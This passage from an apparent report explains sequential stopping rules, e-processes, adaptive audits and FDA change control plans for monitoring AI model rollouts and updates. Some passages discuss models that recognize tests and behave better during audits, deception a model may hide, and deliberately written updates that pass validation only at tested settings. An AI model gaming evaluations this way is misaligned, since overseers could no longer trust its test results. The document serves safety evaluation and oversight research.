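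Moricizine continued in a second trial, which added a placebo group to the two-week period when patients first tried the drug. The board stopped that trial too, in July 1991, after 15 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo in those two weeks. The first trial had given everyone an active drug during this period, so it could not have shown this difference.

CAST stopped after about 15% of the expected deaths. DeMets and Friedman point out that waiting for a quarter or half of them would have harmed more patients unnecessarily. They also stress that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, just as earlier studies had shown. Scores on a safety benchmark can mislead in the same way if they improve while the harm that matters gets worse.

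### Trials that stop early for benefit

Suppose researchers look at the first half of their data and publish that half alone if the effect is very large, but otherwise average it with the second half. On average, this method overstates the effect, because when the first half shows a very large effect by chance, they leave out the second half, which would usually lower the estimate.

In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010), Bassler, Briel and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that addressed the same questions without stopping early. The relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was on average 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early. If the other trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, a trial that stopped early would typically report a cut of about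 43%. The difference was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference once they accounted for the number of events.

Several statisticians objected to the comparison. In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010) argued that trials stop early because their results are large, so sorting trials by whether they stopped early is much like sorting them by result. They said the bias is negligible when averaged over all trials. In the same set of letters, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that early stopping inflates estimates but noted that statisticians can correct for this. They thought the inflation was a poor reason to keep giving patients an inferior treatment when lives are at stake.

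Bassler's team replied that few researchers apply the corrections. When the team included the stopped trials in the comparison group, as Goodman had recommended, the ratio was 0.85, a smaller but still substantial exaggeration.

A simulation in the online textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* partly supports both sides. The true effect was 0.35, and researchers could stop a trial at any of ten looks under Pocock's rule. The average estimated effect was 0.53 in trials with significant results and 0.23 in the others, so comparing the two groups exaggerates the bias, as Goodman and his coauthors said. But the average over all trials was still too high, at 0.45. Pocock's rule makes early stopping easy, and a stricter rule would reduce the bias. The same bias affects A/B tests. If a developer ends one as soon as an update looks good, the real improvement will probably be smaller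 than the test showed.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

A developer watching a live model would like to check the evidence after every response, with no planned end. An e-process allows this because it is a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis, and the measure stays valid whenever the developer chooses to stop.

An e-process can be thought of as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets repeatedly that a model is more harmful than its developer claims. The odds are fair if the claim is true, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds $1, whatever the bets and whenever the betting stops. If the claim is true, the chance that this wealth ever reaches *c* dollars is also at most 1/*c* (Ville's inequality).

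If the gambler quits on reaching $20, and the chance of getting there is *p*, the expected wealth is at least 20*p* dollars. Since the expected wealth cannot exceed $1, *p* is at most 1/20. Stopping at $20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the product, however often anyone checks the data.

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) explains that one way to build an e-process is to multiply likelihood ratios. Each ratio is the probability of an observation under the feared hypothesis divided by its probability under the tolerated one. The paper warns that a valid e-process isn't necessarily useful. For example, a gambler who starts with $1 and never bets will always have $1, which meets the definition of an e-process but can't detect anything.

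### A stopping rule for a model rollout

Suppose a developer tolerates 1 harmful response in 1,000 and fears that an update causes 3 in 1,000. The developer tracks a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the responses so far are at the feared rate and at the tolerated rate. The ratio starts at 1, and the developer halts the rollout when it reaches 20. Each harmful response multiplies the ratio by 0.003/0.001 = 3, and each clean response multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998.

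If 5 of the first 1,000 responses are harmful, the harms multiply the evidence by 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 and the 995 clean responses multiply it by about 0.136. The result is 33, so the rollout has halted by the fifth harm at the latest. Four harms in 1,000 responses would leave the evidence at 11, too little to halt the rollout, although four close together near the start would halt it.

| Number of harms | The rollout halts if the last of them comes no later than response |
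|---|---|
| 3 | 152 |
| 4 | 701 |
| 5 | 1,251 |
| 6 | 1,800 |

A model at the tolerated rate has about a 0.4% chance of producing five harms in its first 1,000 responses. At the feared rate, the chance is still only about 18%, and the model will give an average of between 2,300 and 3,200 responses, seven to ten of them harmful, before the rule stops it. Rates between the two are harder to catch. If the true rate is 1.5 in 1,000, which is above what the developer tolerates, clean responses reduce the evidence faster than harmful ones increase it, and the rule will probably never stop the rollout.

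The rule is essentially the sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. Manufacturers used the method for quality control during the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, but it never became common in clinical trials, possibly because a test can go on indefinitely. This is much less of a drawback for software that stays in service anyway.

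A long safe period can also delay the halt when an update later causes harm. After 10,000 responses at the tolerated rate, the evidence will typically have fallen to about 0.0001. If an update then raises the harm rate to 3 in 1,000, halting takes about four times as many responses as it would from a fresh start. The developer could reset the evidence to 1 at each update, but every reset adds another 5% chance of a false alarm, and these chances accumulate over a long series of updates.

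### Audits with two stopping bounds

The rollout rule measures average harm, but auditors often look for the places where a model does worst. They choose each new test based on the last and stop when they feel they have seen enough. Ordinary statistical methods are not valid when tests are chosen and stopped this way. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) uses two e-processes to address this problem.

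The audit tests two null hypotheses. The model's null is that the system meets a minimum score in every group of inputs above a certain size, such as 5% of all requests. The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will find, within a set budget of tests, a group where the system falls short. The audit has found a failure if the evidence against the model's null reaches 20, and the system has passed that audit if the evidence against the auditor's null reaches 20. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null before the budget runs out, because any remaining test might find a failure. An auditor can therefore stop early to fail a system, but not to pass it.

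In one experiment, researchers planted weaknesses in a simulated system's answers to chemistry questions. An automated auditor that learned where to look found them much more often than auditors with a fixed plan. Some audits reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Few developers should expect to finish that quickly, because the fastest results, at 15 to 25 observations, came from an auditor that already knew where the weakness was.

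The second experiment used a real program that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor did not know the categories, but learned to concentrate on the weak ones and detected that the program fell below the required 83% in some of them.

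Auditors with fixed plans often passed systems with planted weaknesses. The statistics were correct, since those auditors were unlikely to find anything, but a customer could easily have read the result as proof of safety. Passing an audit certifies the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any failure that exists. A model that recognizes audits and behaves better during them could pass even a diligent auditor's audit. The 5% minimum is also far too high for the worst risks of frontier models, which might arise in one request in a million.

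### Alarms that kept firing

The guarantee against false alarms depends on assumptions that real data may not satisfy. In August, Han and Qu (*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, 2026) tested a related alarm on systems that forecast weather, traffic and electricity use and corrected themselves as new data arrived. The alarm assumes that the system's errors are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. It was supposed to go off only when conditions had changed, and the system would then adapt faster.

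The alarm went off in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met the assumption. It went off in all 135 runs on the real data, when a 5% error rate would have allowed about seven. Han and Qu then ran the whole system on artificial data with no change in conditions, and the alarm went off in all 60 runs. The system's continual self-correction was enough to violate the assumption.

During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the system adapting at high speed, which raised its error to 12 times that of the same system without the alarm. With two of the three forecasting models, the errors grew so large that the run had to end. A simpler component that limited the influence of extreme readings did help, although it had no statistical guarantee.

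Many of the alarms on real data may have been correct in a narrow sense, because weather and traffic do change. The forecasts also overlapped heavily, which made successive errors more alike than errors in different users' conversations with a chatbot would be. Even so, an alarm that always goes off is no help in deciding when to act. Han and Qu recommend testing every such monitor on data where nothing is wrong, and they note that none of the available methods limits the harm from responding to a false alarm. For a model rollout, pausing the expansion is a fairly safe response, but automatically retraining the model is not.

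### Applying stopping rules to a live model

Harmful responses are likely to come in clusters, for instance when one person finds a way around the safeguards and uses it repeatedly. Suppose the harm rate is exactly the tolerated 1 in 1,000, but harms arrive in bursts of five, about 5,000 responses apart on average. The first burst will halt the rollout if it comes within roughly the first 1,250 responses. The chance of that is 22%, compared with the intended 5% limit on false alarms. Counting affected users or separate incidents instead of responses would remove much of this error, though not when a method spreads from one user to another.

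Delay is harder to fix. If a service gives 10 million responses a day and people take a week to report harm, a model at the feared rate of 3 harms in 1,000 responses will have caused about 210,000 harms before the first report arrives. The reports may also arrive unevenly, as the missing deaths did in CAST. If the developer detects only a third of the harms, the feared rate will look like the tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, and the rule will probably never halt the rollout.

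Developers can watch for indirect signs while they wait for outcomes, but these signs miss some changes. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in learning which of about 590,000 card transactions were fraudulent. Indirect measures always detected a change in the kinds of transaction, but they missed changes in which transactions were fraudulent when the transactions themselves looked the same. A chatbot's developer can also read its answers, which helps with obvious harms but less with advice that only turns out to be bad months later.

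Another difficulty is who has the power to stop a trial or rollout. A US government health institute with no drug sales to lose sponsored CAST, and the monitoring board was independent of the investigators. A developer that monitors its own rollout decides what counts as harm, chooses what rate of it to tolerate, and loses money if it stops. An outside committee with direct access to the data and thresholds set before launch would make a decision like the launch of the GPT-4o update harder to rationalize. But the committee could only advise unless a law or contract made its recommendations binding.

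The committee would also have to work differently from a medical one. A board that meets twice a year, or even one that can hold a call within weeks, is far too slow for a product that gives thousands of responses a minute. Software would have to pause the rollout as soon as the evidence reached the threshold, and the committee would then decide whether to resume. A medical trial, by contrast, continues until people decide to stop it.

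To pause a hosted model effectively, the developer also needs an older version ready to restore. Nobody can recall published weights, so any stopping rule has to be applied before publication. The developer could first offer the model only through its own servers, then publish the weights after enough users had tried it without the rule being triggered. This would provide evidence about the released model, but not about versions that others later make by fine-tuning it.

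## Approving a long series of updates

A stopping rule protects users while a developer rolls out one version. A developer that updates a model every few weeks has to decide repeatedly whether to stop a rollout, and an error rate that is tolerable for one decision may be far too high over twenty updates.

Bio-creep is the danger that a program gradually gets worse through a series of changes that each passed a non-inferiority test. If each version is allowed to be 2 percentage points worse than the last, ten updates could lose 20 points. Performance can decline this way even when every test result is correct. Suppose a program is right 80% of the time, the margin is 2 points, and each new version is truly 1 point worse than its predecessor. With 20,000 test cases per version, each update has a 70–80% chance of passing, and passing is the correct result because the loss is within the margin.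 After ten such updates, the program is right 70% of the time.

The other danger is repeated testing. If every proposed update is bad and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is over half after 14 updates and 64% after 20 (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). With a stricter test that has a 0.5% error rate, the chance still passes one half at the 139th update. Alpha spending solves a similar problem within one trial, but a series of updates has no planned end.

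### Choosing what to compare an update with

Feng and colleagues looked for a policy that would let a maker of medical software deploy updates without asking the regulator each time. They assumed that the maker might propose any change, even a harmful one, and that each change would be judged only on data collected after it was proposed.

The acceptability rule requires an update to be non-inferior to a reference version on every endpoint and superior on at least one. Suppose a program detects 80% of cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of healthy people (its specificity), and the non-inferiority margin is 5 points. A version with 76% sensitivity and 83% specificity is acceptable. A version with 79% on both is unacceptable because it improves neither. A version with 74% sensitivity and 90% specificity is also unacceptable, because its sensitivity drops by 6 points, which exceeds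 the margin.

Requiring each update to improve at least one measure does not prevent bio-creep. One update could lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 points of specificity, and the next could lose 2.5 points of specificity and gain 1.25 points of sensitivity. Each update is acceptable compared with the version it replaces, but together they leave the program 1.25 points worse on both measures.

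The choice of reference version therefore matters a great deal. A maker could compare each update with the version now in use or with the first one the regulator approved. Feng and colleagues evaluated both policies with a 5% error rate per test. They also evaluated approving every update and never updating, and designed two policies that limit errors over the whole series.

The simpler of these limits the bad approval count. An approval is bad if the new version is not an acceptable replacement for every version approved before it, so a slow decline counts as an error even when each step is small. The count is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window. In the simulations, the window was 15 time points, with one proposal at each. The maker starts with an error allowance of 0.2, uses part of it for each test, and gets that part back when the test leaves the window. If the maker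 spreads the allowance evenly, each test has an error rate of about 1.3%. With an infinitely long window, the maker would never get any of the allowance back, and eventually almost no update could pass.

Each test compares the update with the oldest approved version first, then with later ones in order, and stops at the first failure. Because the update must pass every comparison, each comparison can use the test's full share of the allowance.

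The other policy allows more bad approvals as the maker sets new benchmarks, which are versions shown to be superior to the previous benchmark. It limits the number of bad approvals divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks. Feng and colleagues did not count ordinary approvals in the denominator, because a maker could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

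### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points. In the first simulation, 200 proposals followed the pattern of alternating losses described above. In the second, the first 15 of 100 proposals improved, and the rest switched between getting worse and getting better every ten proposals. The third had 40 proposals from a maker that kept retraining its program on more data. In the fourth, each of 20 proposals was 4 points better on both measures than the version in use.

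Each cell below gives the largest bad approval count, then the average sensitivity over the whole run.

| Policy | Slow decline | Rise and fall | More training data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | – | 15.00 / 76.2% | 3.84 / 92.2% | 0 / 79.0% |
| Compare with the last version | 1.18 / 76.1% | 0.02 / 79.1% | 0.08 / 84.0% | 0 / 77.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 0.06 / 78.1% | 6.30 / 76.6% | 0.10 / 84.5% | 0 / 77.9% |
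| Limit the bad approval count | 0 / 78.4% | 0 / 78.7% | 0.02 / 82.5% | 0 / 75.3% |
| Limit it, with credit for progress | 0 / 78.4% | 0 / 78.7% | 0.04 / 82.5% | 0 / 75.7% |
| Never update | 0 / 78.8% | 0 / 69.7% | 0 / 57.4% | 0 / 68.2% |

Comparing each update with the previous version failed to stop a slow decline. The maker got about nine updates approved, and sensitivity ended at 71.5%, compared with 78.8% for a program that never changed. Comparing each update with the first version mostly prevented this but failed when the proposed updates improved and then worsened. Once the program had improved well beyond the original, a new version could lose most of that improvement and still pass. Neither comparator is safe in every case, so the FDA's choice of comparator for medical software matters.

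The two policies with error control kept bad approvals close to zero throughout, but they delayed good updates. When the maker kept adding data, every policy except never updating ended with a sensitivity of 95–96%. But over the whole run, approving everything would have caught about 97 more cases per 1,000 sick patients than limiting the bad approval count. When every proposal was a large improvement, the maker got about three updates approved under that limit, compared with 18 under the policy of approving everything.

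Feng and colleagues say that the policies did not substantially reduce the ability to approve good updates. That description fits the final versions better than the averages. They also concede that no such policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

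### Populations that change

These guarantees assume that the patients and the data stay the same. The tests use past data to predict how two versions will compare in future, and that prediction can fail when conditions change. In a further simulation, every proposed update was worse on average than the version in use. Limiting the bad approval count still worked when the accuracy of all versions rose and fell together, but when their accuracy rose and fell at different times, bad updates sometimes looked superior. Average sensitivity was then 69%, compared with 71% for never updating. By the end of the run, sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77%.

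*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) adds the option of making no prediction and referring the patient to a human expert, for a fixed loss. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from referring every patient to approving every update, and gives each a weight. After each batch of labeled data, it multiplies a strategy's weight by *e*<sup>−*λL*</sup>, where *L* is the strategy's loss on that batch and *λ* sets the speed of learning. In the simulations, *λ* was about 1.6. At that value, if two strategies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.1 per batch, the worse one has 4% of the other's weight after ten batches.

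If the population changes by no more than a known amount between batches, the average loss stays below the loss from always referring patients plus a margin. In the simulations, that margin was 60% of the loss from always referring, so the guarantee is loose. The method performed better than this guarantee suggests. With 12 strategies to choose from, it matched or beat the best single strategy in all four simulations, including one in which the population shifted every time a standard test approved an update.

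Feng also tested the method on a program that predicted deaths in hospital, using ten years of records from more than 40,000 intensive care patients. Without updates, the program's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. With quarterly retraining, the method kept the average loss at about 0.08. A locked algorithm can therefore get worse too, because the patients change. The method tracks only one measure of performance, though, and needs the correct answer for every case it learns from.

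### How a reused benchmark misleads

Fresh labeled data is expensive. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom worked at the FDA, note in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) that assembling a new test set for every change may be impractical when changes are small and frequent. AI developers usually run each version on the same benchmarks.

Reusing a benchmark is risky because the developer learns from the scores. Suppose a developer makes 100 sets of random guesses for a benchmark of 500 true-or-false questions and sees each set's score. It flips every answer in the sets that scored below half, then combines all the sets by majority vote. The combined version will score about 64% on the benchmark and 50% on new questions. The developer never sees the correct answers, but it learns a good deal about them from the scores.

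The remedy in the 2022 paper starts with rounding the reported scores, so that each reveals less, and correcting for the number of changes tested. The standard correction rejects too many good updates when successive versions are similar. A method that accounts for the similarity approves considerably more of them.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, go further and hide the scores completely. In each round an AI system proposes several changes to itself, and it learns only which one was accepted, if any. Suppose there are eight candidates per round, and the system has had two accepted in the first nine rounds. Those two acceptances could have happened in 36 pairs of rounds, with 64 choices of candidates, which makes 2,304 possible histories. For any one history, the next candidates do not depend on the test data in any other way, so an ordinary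 statistical test is valid. The method divides the error budget among all the histories that could have occurred. In round *t*, after *p* acceptances, with *K* candidates per round and a total error rate *α*, each comparison gets

*α* / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*<sup>*p*+1</sup>],

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the rounds with an acceptance. If *α* is 5%, this is 0.16% in the first round and about 2 in a billion in the tenth round after two acceptances. That sounds impossibly strict, but the required z-score only rises from about 3 to about 6, so a large test set can still detect a big improvement.

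In the experiment, a small language model spent 200 rounds improving a program that classifies forest cover. When the candidate that looked best on a reused set of 2,000 examples was accepted, 75 of the roughly 390 accepted changes over 30 runs were false improvements. The new method accepted about 96 changes, none of them false, and its final programs were just as good.

The experiment is weaker evidence that reusing a benchmark is itself harmful. A standard correction for the number of tests also led to no false improvements, even though it ignores what the system learns from the results. With 2,000 examples, however, it blocked most of the progress. Even with the worst method, the benchmark overstated the final improvement by less than half a percentage point. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reusing a benchmark often does less damage in practice than it could in theory.

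### Continual validation

A developer that can simulate new test data does not need to reuse old data. Sun and colleagues use this in continual validation, their proposed method for agents like the one that judges whether two drug products are bioequivalent. The method is designed to keep the Type I error rate of every decision at or below 5%, however many updates the agent receives.

1. The developer freezes the new version, including its model, instructions, tools and decision rules.
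2. If the version uses new kinds of information, the validator adds scenarios in which that information varies.
3. The validator simulates new studies in every scenario, all with products that are not equivalent. Whenever the agent declares two products equivalent, it has made a Type I error.
4. The validator runs the new version and a fixed reference analysis on the same studies, then calculates an upper confidence bound on the new version's error rate.
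5. The developer deploys the version only if the bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario.

The threshold is below 5% to leave room for mistakes in the validation itself. In the experiments, the chance of ever approving a version above the threshold was at most 0.5%. The reference analysis uses 0.1% of this, and the updates share the other 0.4%. Update *r* receives

*δ*<sub>*r*</sub> = 6 × 0.004 / (*π*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sup>2</sup>).

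Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to *π*<sup>2</sup>/6, the shares total at most 0.4%, even over infinitely many updates. The last column below gives the upper bound for a version that makes an error in 4.3% of 500,000 simulated studies, without using the comparison with the reference analysis.

| Update | Allowance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.243% | 4.39% |
| 2 | 0.061% | 4.40% |
| 10 | 0.0024% | 4.42% |
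| 1,000 | 0.00000024% | 4.47% |

The allowance shrinks by a factor of a million, but the bound barely changes, so this version would pass even if it were the thousandth update. Failed updates also use up their share, because otherwise a developer could keep resubmitting bad versions until one passed by luck. Bio-creep cannot occur in the scenarios tested, because every version faces the same fixed threshold.

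Sun and colleagues compared continual validation with four alternatives for the bioequivalence agent and the shopping-app agent. They ran each method 20 times, again with Claude as the developer, and reported power as a share of what an ideal developer achieved by deploying only updates known to be valid.

| Method | Bioequivalence: runs above 5% / highest error rate / power | Shopping app: runs above 5% / highest error rate / power |
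|---|---|---|
| No validation | 20 of 20 / 9.8% / 129% | 12 of 20 / 18.3% / 107% |
| Deploy if power improves | 20 of 20 / 9.8% / 134% | 19 of 20 / 81.7% / 255% |
| Reused benchmark | 4 of 20 / 6.0% / 90% | 0 of 20 / 4.4% / 98% |
| Fixed menu of settings, tested once | 0 of 20 / 4.5% / 52% | 0 of 20 / 4.3% / 80% |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 / 4.5% / 82% | 0 of 20 / 4.4% / 96% |

For the shopping app, testing only whether an update helped was worse than not testing at all. The easiest way to detect more good features is to approve more features of every kind, and one version launched 82% of the useless ones.

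Continual validation rejected 81 of the 198 bioequivalence updates. Of these, 62 were truly above the threshold, and the other 19 were too close to it to tell. In one run with the shopping app, Claude proposed checking the results every day, which would have raised the error rate to about 17%. After that proposal was rejected, Claude wrote a rule that passed. It allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and used a slightly stricter threshold on the last day, which is much the same solution that statisticians found for interim analyses.

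The reused benchmark approved versions that exceeded 5% only in scenarios where the drugs' effects varied between doses by an amount that the stored tests did not include. This is a more ordinary cause of failure than the random guesses described above.

Sun and colleagues then wrote four updates to exploit this kind of gap. The validation scenarios had 24, 36 or 48 volunteers. The four updates worked properly at those sizes but used a laxer rule at some others, such as 30 and 42. Continual validation with fixed scenarios approved all four in each of three runs, and the error rate at the untested sizes reached 9.8%. When the validator also drew scenarios at random after each version was frozen, it rejected all four every time, with little loss of power.

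Random scenarios still come from a range someone chose. Error rates after the prewritten updates reached 6.5% when volunteers dropped out for reasons related to their results, a case the range did not include.

Cost is another limit. A full run of the bioequivalence agent costs about $1.50, so 500,000 studies in one scenario would cost about $750,000. With up to 936 scenarios, testing one update could cost roughly $700 million. The researchers avoided this cost by testing only the decision rules. That works for an agent whose every path ends in a fixed calculation, but not for a general chatbot, which has no fixed list of paths to test.

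### Which frontier model risks have the necessary data

All these methods need a measurable endpoint, and they work best with fresh test data and a known range of scenarios. The risks from frontier models vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Risk | Measurable endpoint | Fresh test data | Known scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in a narrow task, such as extracting facts from medical notes | Yes | Yes, if people label it | Mostly |
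| Answering forbidden requests | Yes, with some grading errors | Yes | No, since attackers invent new methods |
| Ability to break into networks | Yes | Scarce, since realistic test networks are expensive | Partly |
| Flattery that harms users over months | Only through indirect signs | Yes for conversations, slowly for outcomes | Partly |
| Deception and unauthorized actions | Partly, since a model may hide them | Yes, but the model may recognize the test | No |
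| A catastrophe that has never happened | No | No | No |

The methods suit narrow tasks best, and for those tasks the hospital or company using the model may be better able to apply them than its developer. They could also work for some rare harms. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives a forbidden answer to fewer than 1 in a million ordinary requests. With the allowances in continual validation, the first update would need about 6 million responses without a forbidden answer, and the tenth about 10.6 million. A popular chatbot could produce that many, but the developer would learn little from ordinary requests about what a determined attacker could extract.

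Deception is much harder to test in this way. Sun and colleagues assume that a version cannot distinguish simulated studies from real ones, but recent models recognize many of the tests they are given. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test is like the updates that followed the proper rule only at the tested sample sizes. Random scenarios exposed those updates because the versions misbehaved in some of them, but they would not expose a model that recognizes every simulated scenario as a test.

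The acceptability rule also needs changing for safety. With a 5-point margin on every endpoint, a version that deceived users 4 points more often would be acceptable if it wrote better code. A developer could choose a much smaller margin for deception, but would then need far more test data. Requiring an update to pass many safety tests can also block harmless updates. If a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing each of 50 independent tests, it has only a 0.5% chance of passing them all. Some of the blocked updates would repair safeguards, so delaying them can be dangerous.

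Comparing each update with all earlier approved versions, or with a fixed standard, is easier to adopt. A developer that has kept its old weights can do this for anything it already measures. These comparisons would not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI responded to that update by returning to an older version. The policies that Feng and colleagues studied don't include that option, so a developer would need to add it.

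Somebody also has to count the attempts, because developers try many candidate versions before they propose one for release, and every candidate tested on the same evaluation uses up some of the error allowance. A company can keep this count and an auditor could check it, but nobody can count the attempts once the weights are public. If 1,000 groups each fine-tuned a model into something harmful and ran a test with a 5% error rate, about 50 would pass.

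## FDA change control plans for medical software

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists the changes a manufacturer may make to a medical device once it is on sale, and the tests each change must pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission.

Under a change control plan, the FDA reviews the planned changes and their tests once, in advance, and the maker runs the tests itself each time it updates the device. This works only if the maker can predict what it will want to change.

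### From locked algorithms to section 515C

Even ordinary devices change often. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, the FDA had approved 1,678 devices through premarket approval and received 53,315 supplements, which are requests to change those devices. That is about 32 requests per device. Software that improves with every new batch of data would add many more, unless its maker kept it locked and left the data unused.

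In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed change control plans. The agency began authorizing them as early as 2020, before it had explicit power from Congress to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave it that power in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on drugs and devices. Under that section, a maker needs no supplement or new 510(k) notification for a change consistent with its authorized plan. The changed device must keep its intended use. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to notify it if the device stops working as the plan intended.

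The FDA issued draft guidance on change control plans for machine learning in April 2023, then broadened it to AI in general in the final version of December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found few other differences in which changes qualify or what a plan must contain, though RAPS noted a new section on tracking versions.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) reports that the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policies. The 2024 text had taken its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order and endorsed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The main recommendations appear unchanged. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) still calls for the same three parts, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown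 and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions the decision flowchart and example scenarios that the earlier version also had. Both versions are recommendations, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part of a change control plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) advises manufacturers to include only a few specific changes that they can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from other scanners, adding an input such as the patient's age, and improving performance in a subgroup of the existing patients.

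The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every customer will get the same version. A hospital's copy could adapt to local patients, for example, if the plan explains which local conditions justify it. The FDA will consider plans in which software installs its own updates, but suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components, and the FDA provides a long checklist of questions for them.

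| Component | What the maker explains | Example from the FDA's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect and label new data, and keep test cases away from its developers | If it uses test data repeatedly, how will it avoid learning too much from the results? |
| Retraining | Which parts of the program can change, and what prompts retraining | How will it make sure that other functions stay the same? |
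| Performance evaluation | The measures, statistical tests and passing scores | How will it check that better sensitivity does not cost too much specificity? |
| Update procedures | How it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device | Does it have criteria for restoring an earlier version? |

The maker must commit to recording any failed test and not releasing the change. It may test again if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as faulty test equipment. Retesting in such cases is reasonable, but each new attempt gives a bad update another chance to pass. The FDA asks for a statistical test of each change but sets no limit on the number of false approvals over a series of changes.

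The third part is an impact assessment. It compares the device with each change to the unmodified device, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Such an assessment could have helped OpenAI before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. But the device maker writes the assessment before any of the changes exist and can only predict their effects, so the FDA also wants the protocol to include tests of the whole device with the changes combined.

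### Which changes need a new submission

Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the maker goes through these steps for each change.

1. It checks whether the plan describes the change. If not, the FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices apply, and a significant change needs a new submission.
2. If the plan does describe the change, the maker follows the protocol. If the new version meets the criteria, the maker records the change in its own files and releases it.
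3. If the maker cannot follow the protocol, it will probably need a new submission even though the change is on the list.

The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion analyzer for doctors | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
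| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Ultrasound assistant for shoulders | Retraining that improves both sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in a subgroup of children |
| Feeding tube checker for chest X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same images |

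In the ventilator example, the retrained program still needs a submission even if it is as good as the maker hoped, because the maker used a different method to prove this from the one the FDA had agreed to.

If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded. Selling it across state lines is then illegal, and the government can seize it or get a court order against the maker. A maker can skip a listed change, or ask for ordinary approval instead, without breaking the plan.

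If the maker wants to change the plan itself, it generally has to submit the device and the revised plan for review, so it can't simply loosen a passing score after a new version misses it. The FDA expects to negotiate over plans before it authorizes them. If it can't resolve its objections, it may still authorize the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

The FDA recommends that makers use the label to tell users that the device has a change control plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should omit planned changes that the maker has not yet installed, since these could mislead users. Devices that carry a unique identifier need a new one for each new version, which helps investigators link an injury to the version that caused it.

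The FDA also expects the maker to track adverse events and performance as it installs updates. Rollback gets less attention, appearing in the checklist as a question about whether the maker has criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version "if applicable."

### A patient monitor that learns to predict

The FDA's most detailed example is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software to reduce false alarms. Their rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

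The FDA does not supply the numbers, so suppose the original software detects 90% of unstable episodes and the non-inferiority margin is 3 percentage points. The maker tests each version on a separate set of 2,000 unstable episodes, and the retrained software detects 89%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.9 points worse to 0.9 points better, which is within the margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker can update the label, tell its users and release the new version.

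Each new version is always compared with the original device, so small losses cannot keep accumulating unnoticed as they do in bio-creep. Suppose the next version truly detects 87%. That is 2 points below the 89% version, which is within the margin, but 3 points below the original, so it has only about a 2.5% chance of passing.

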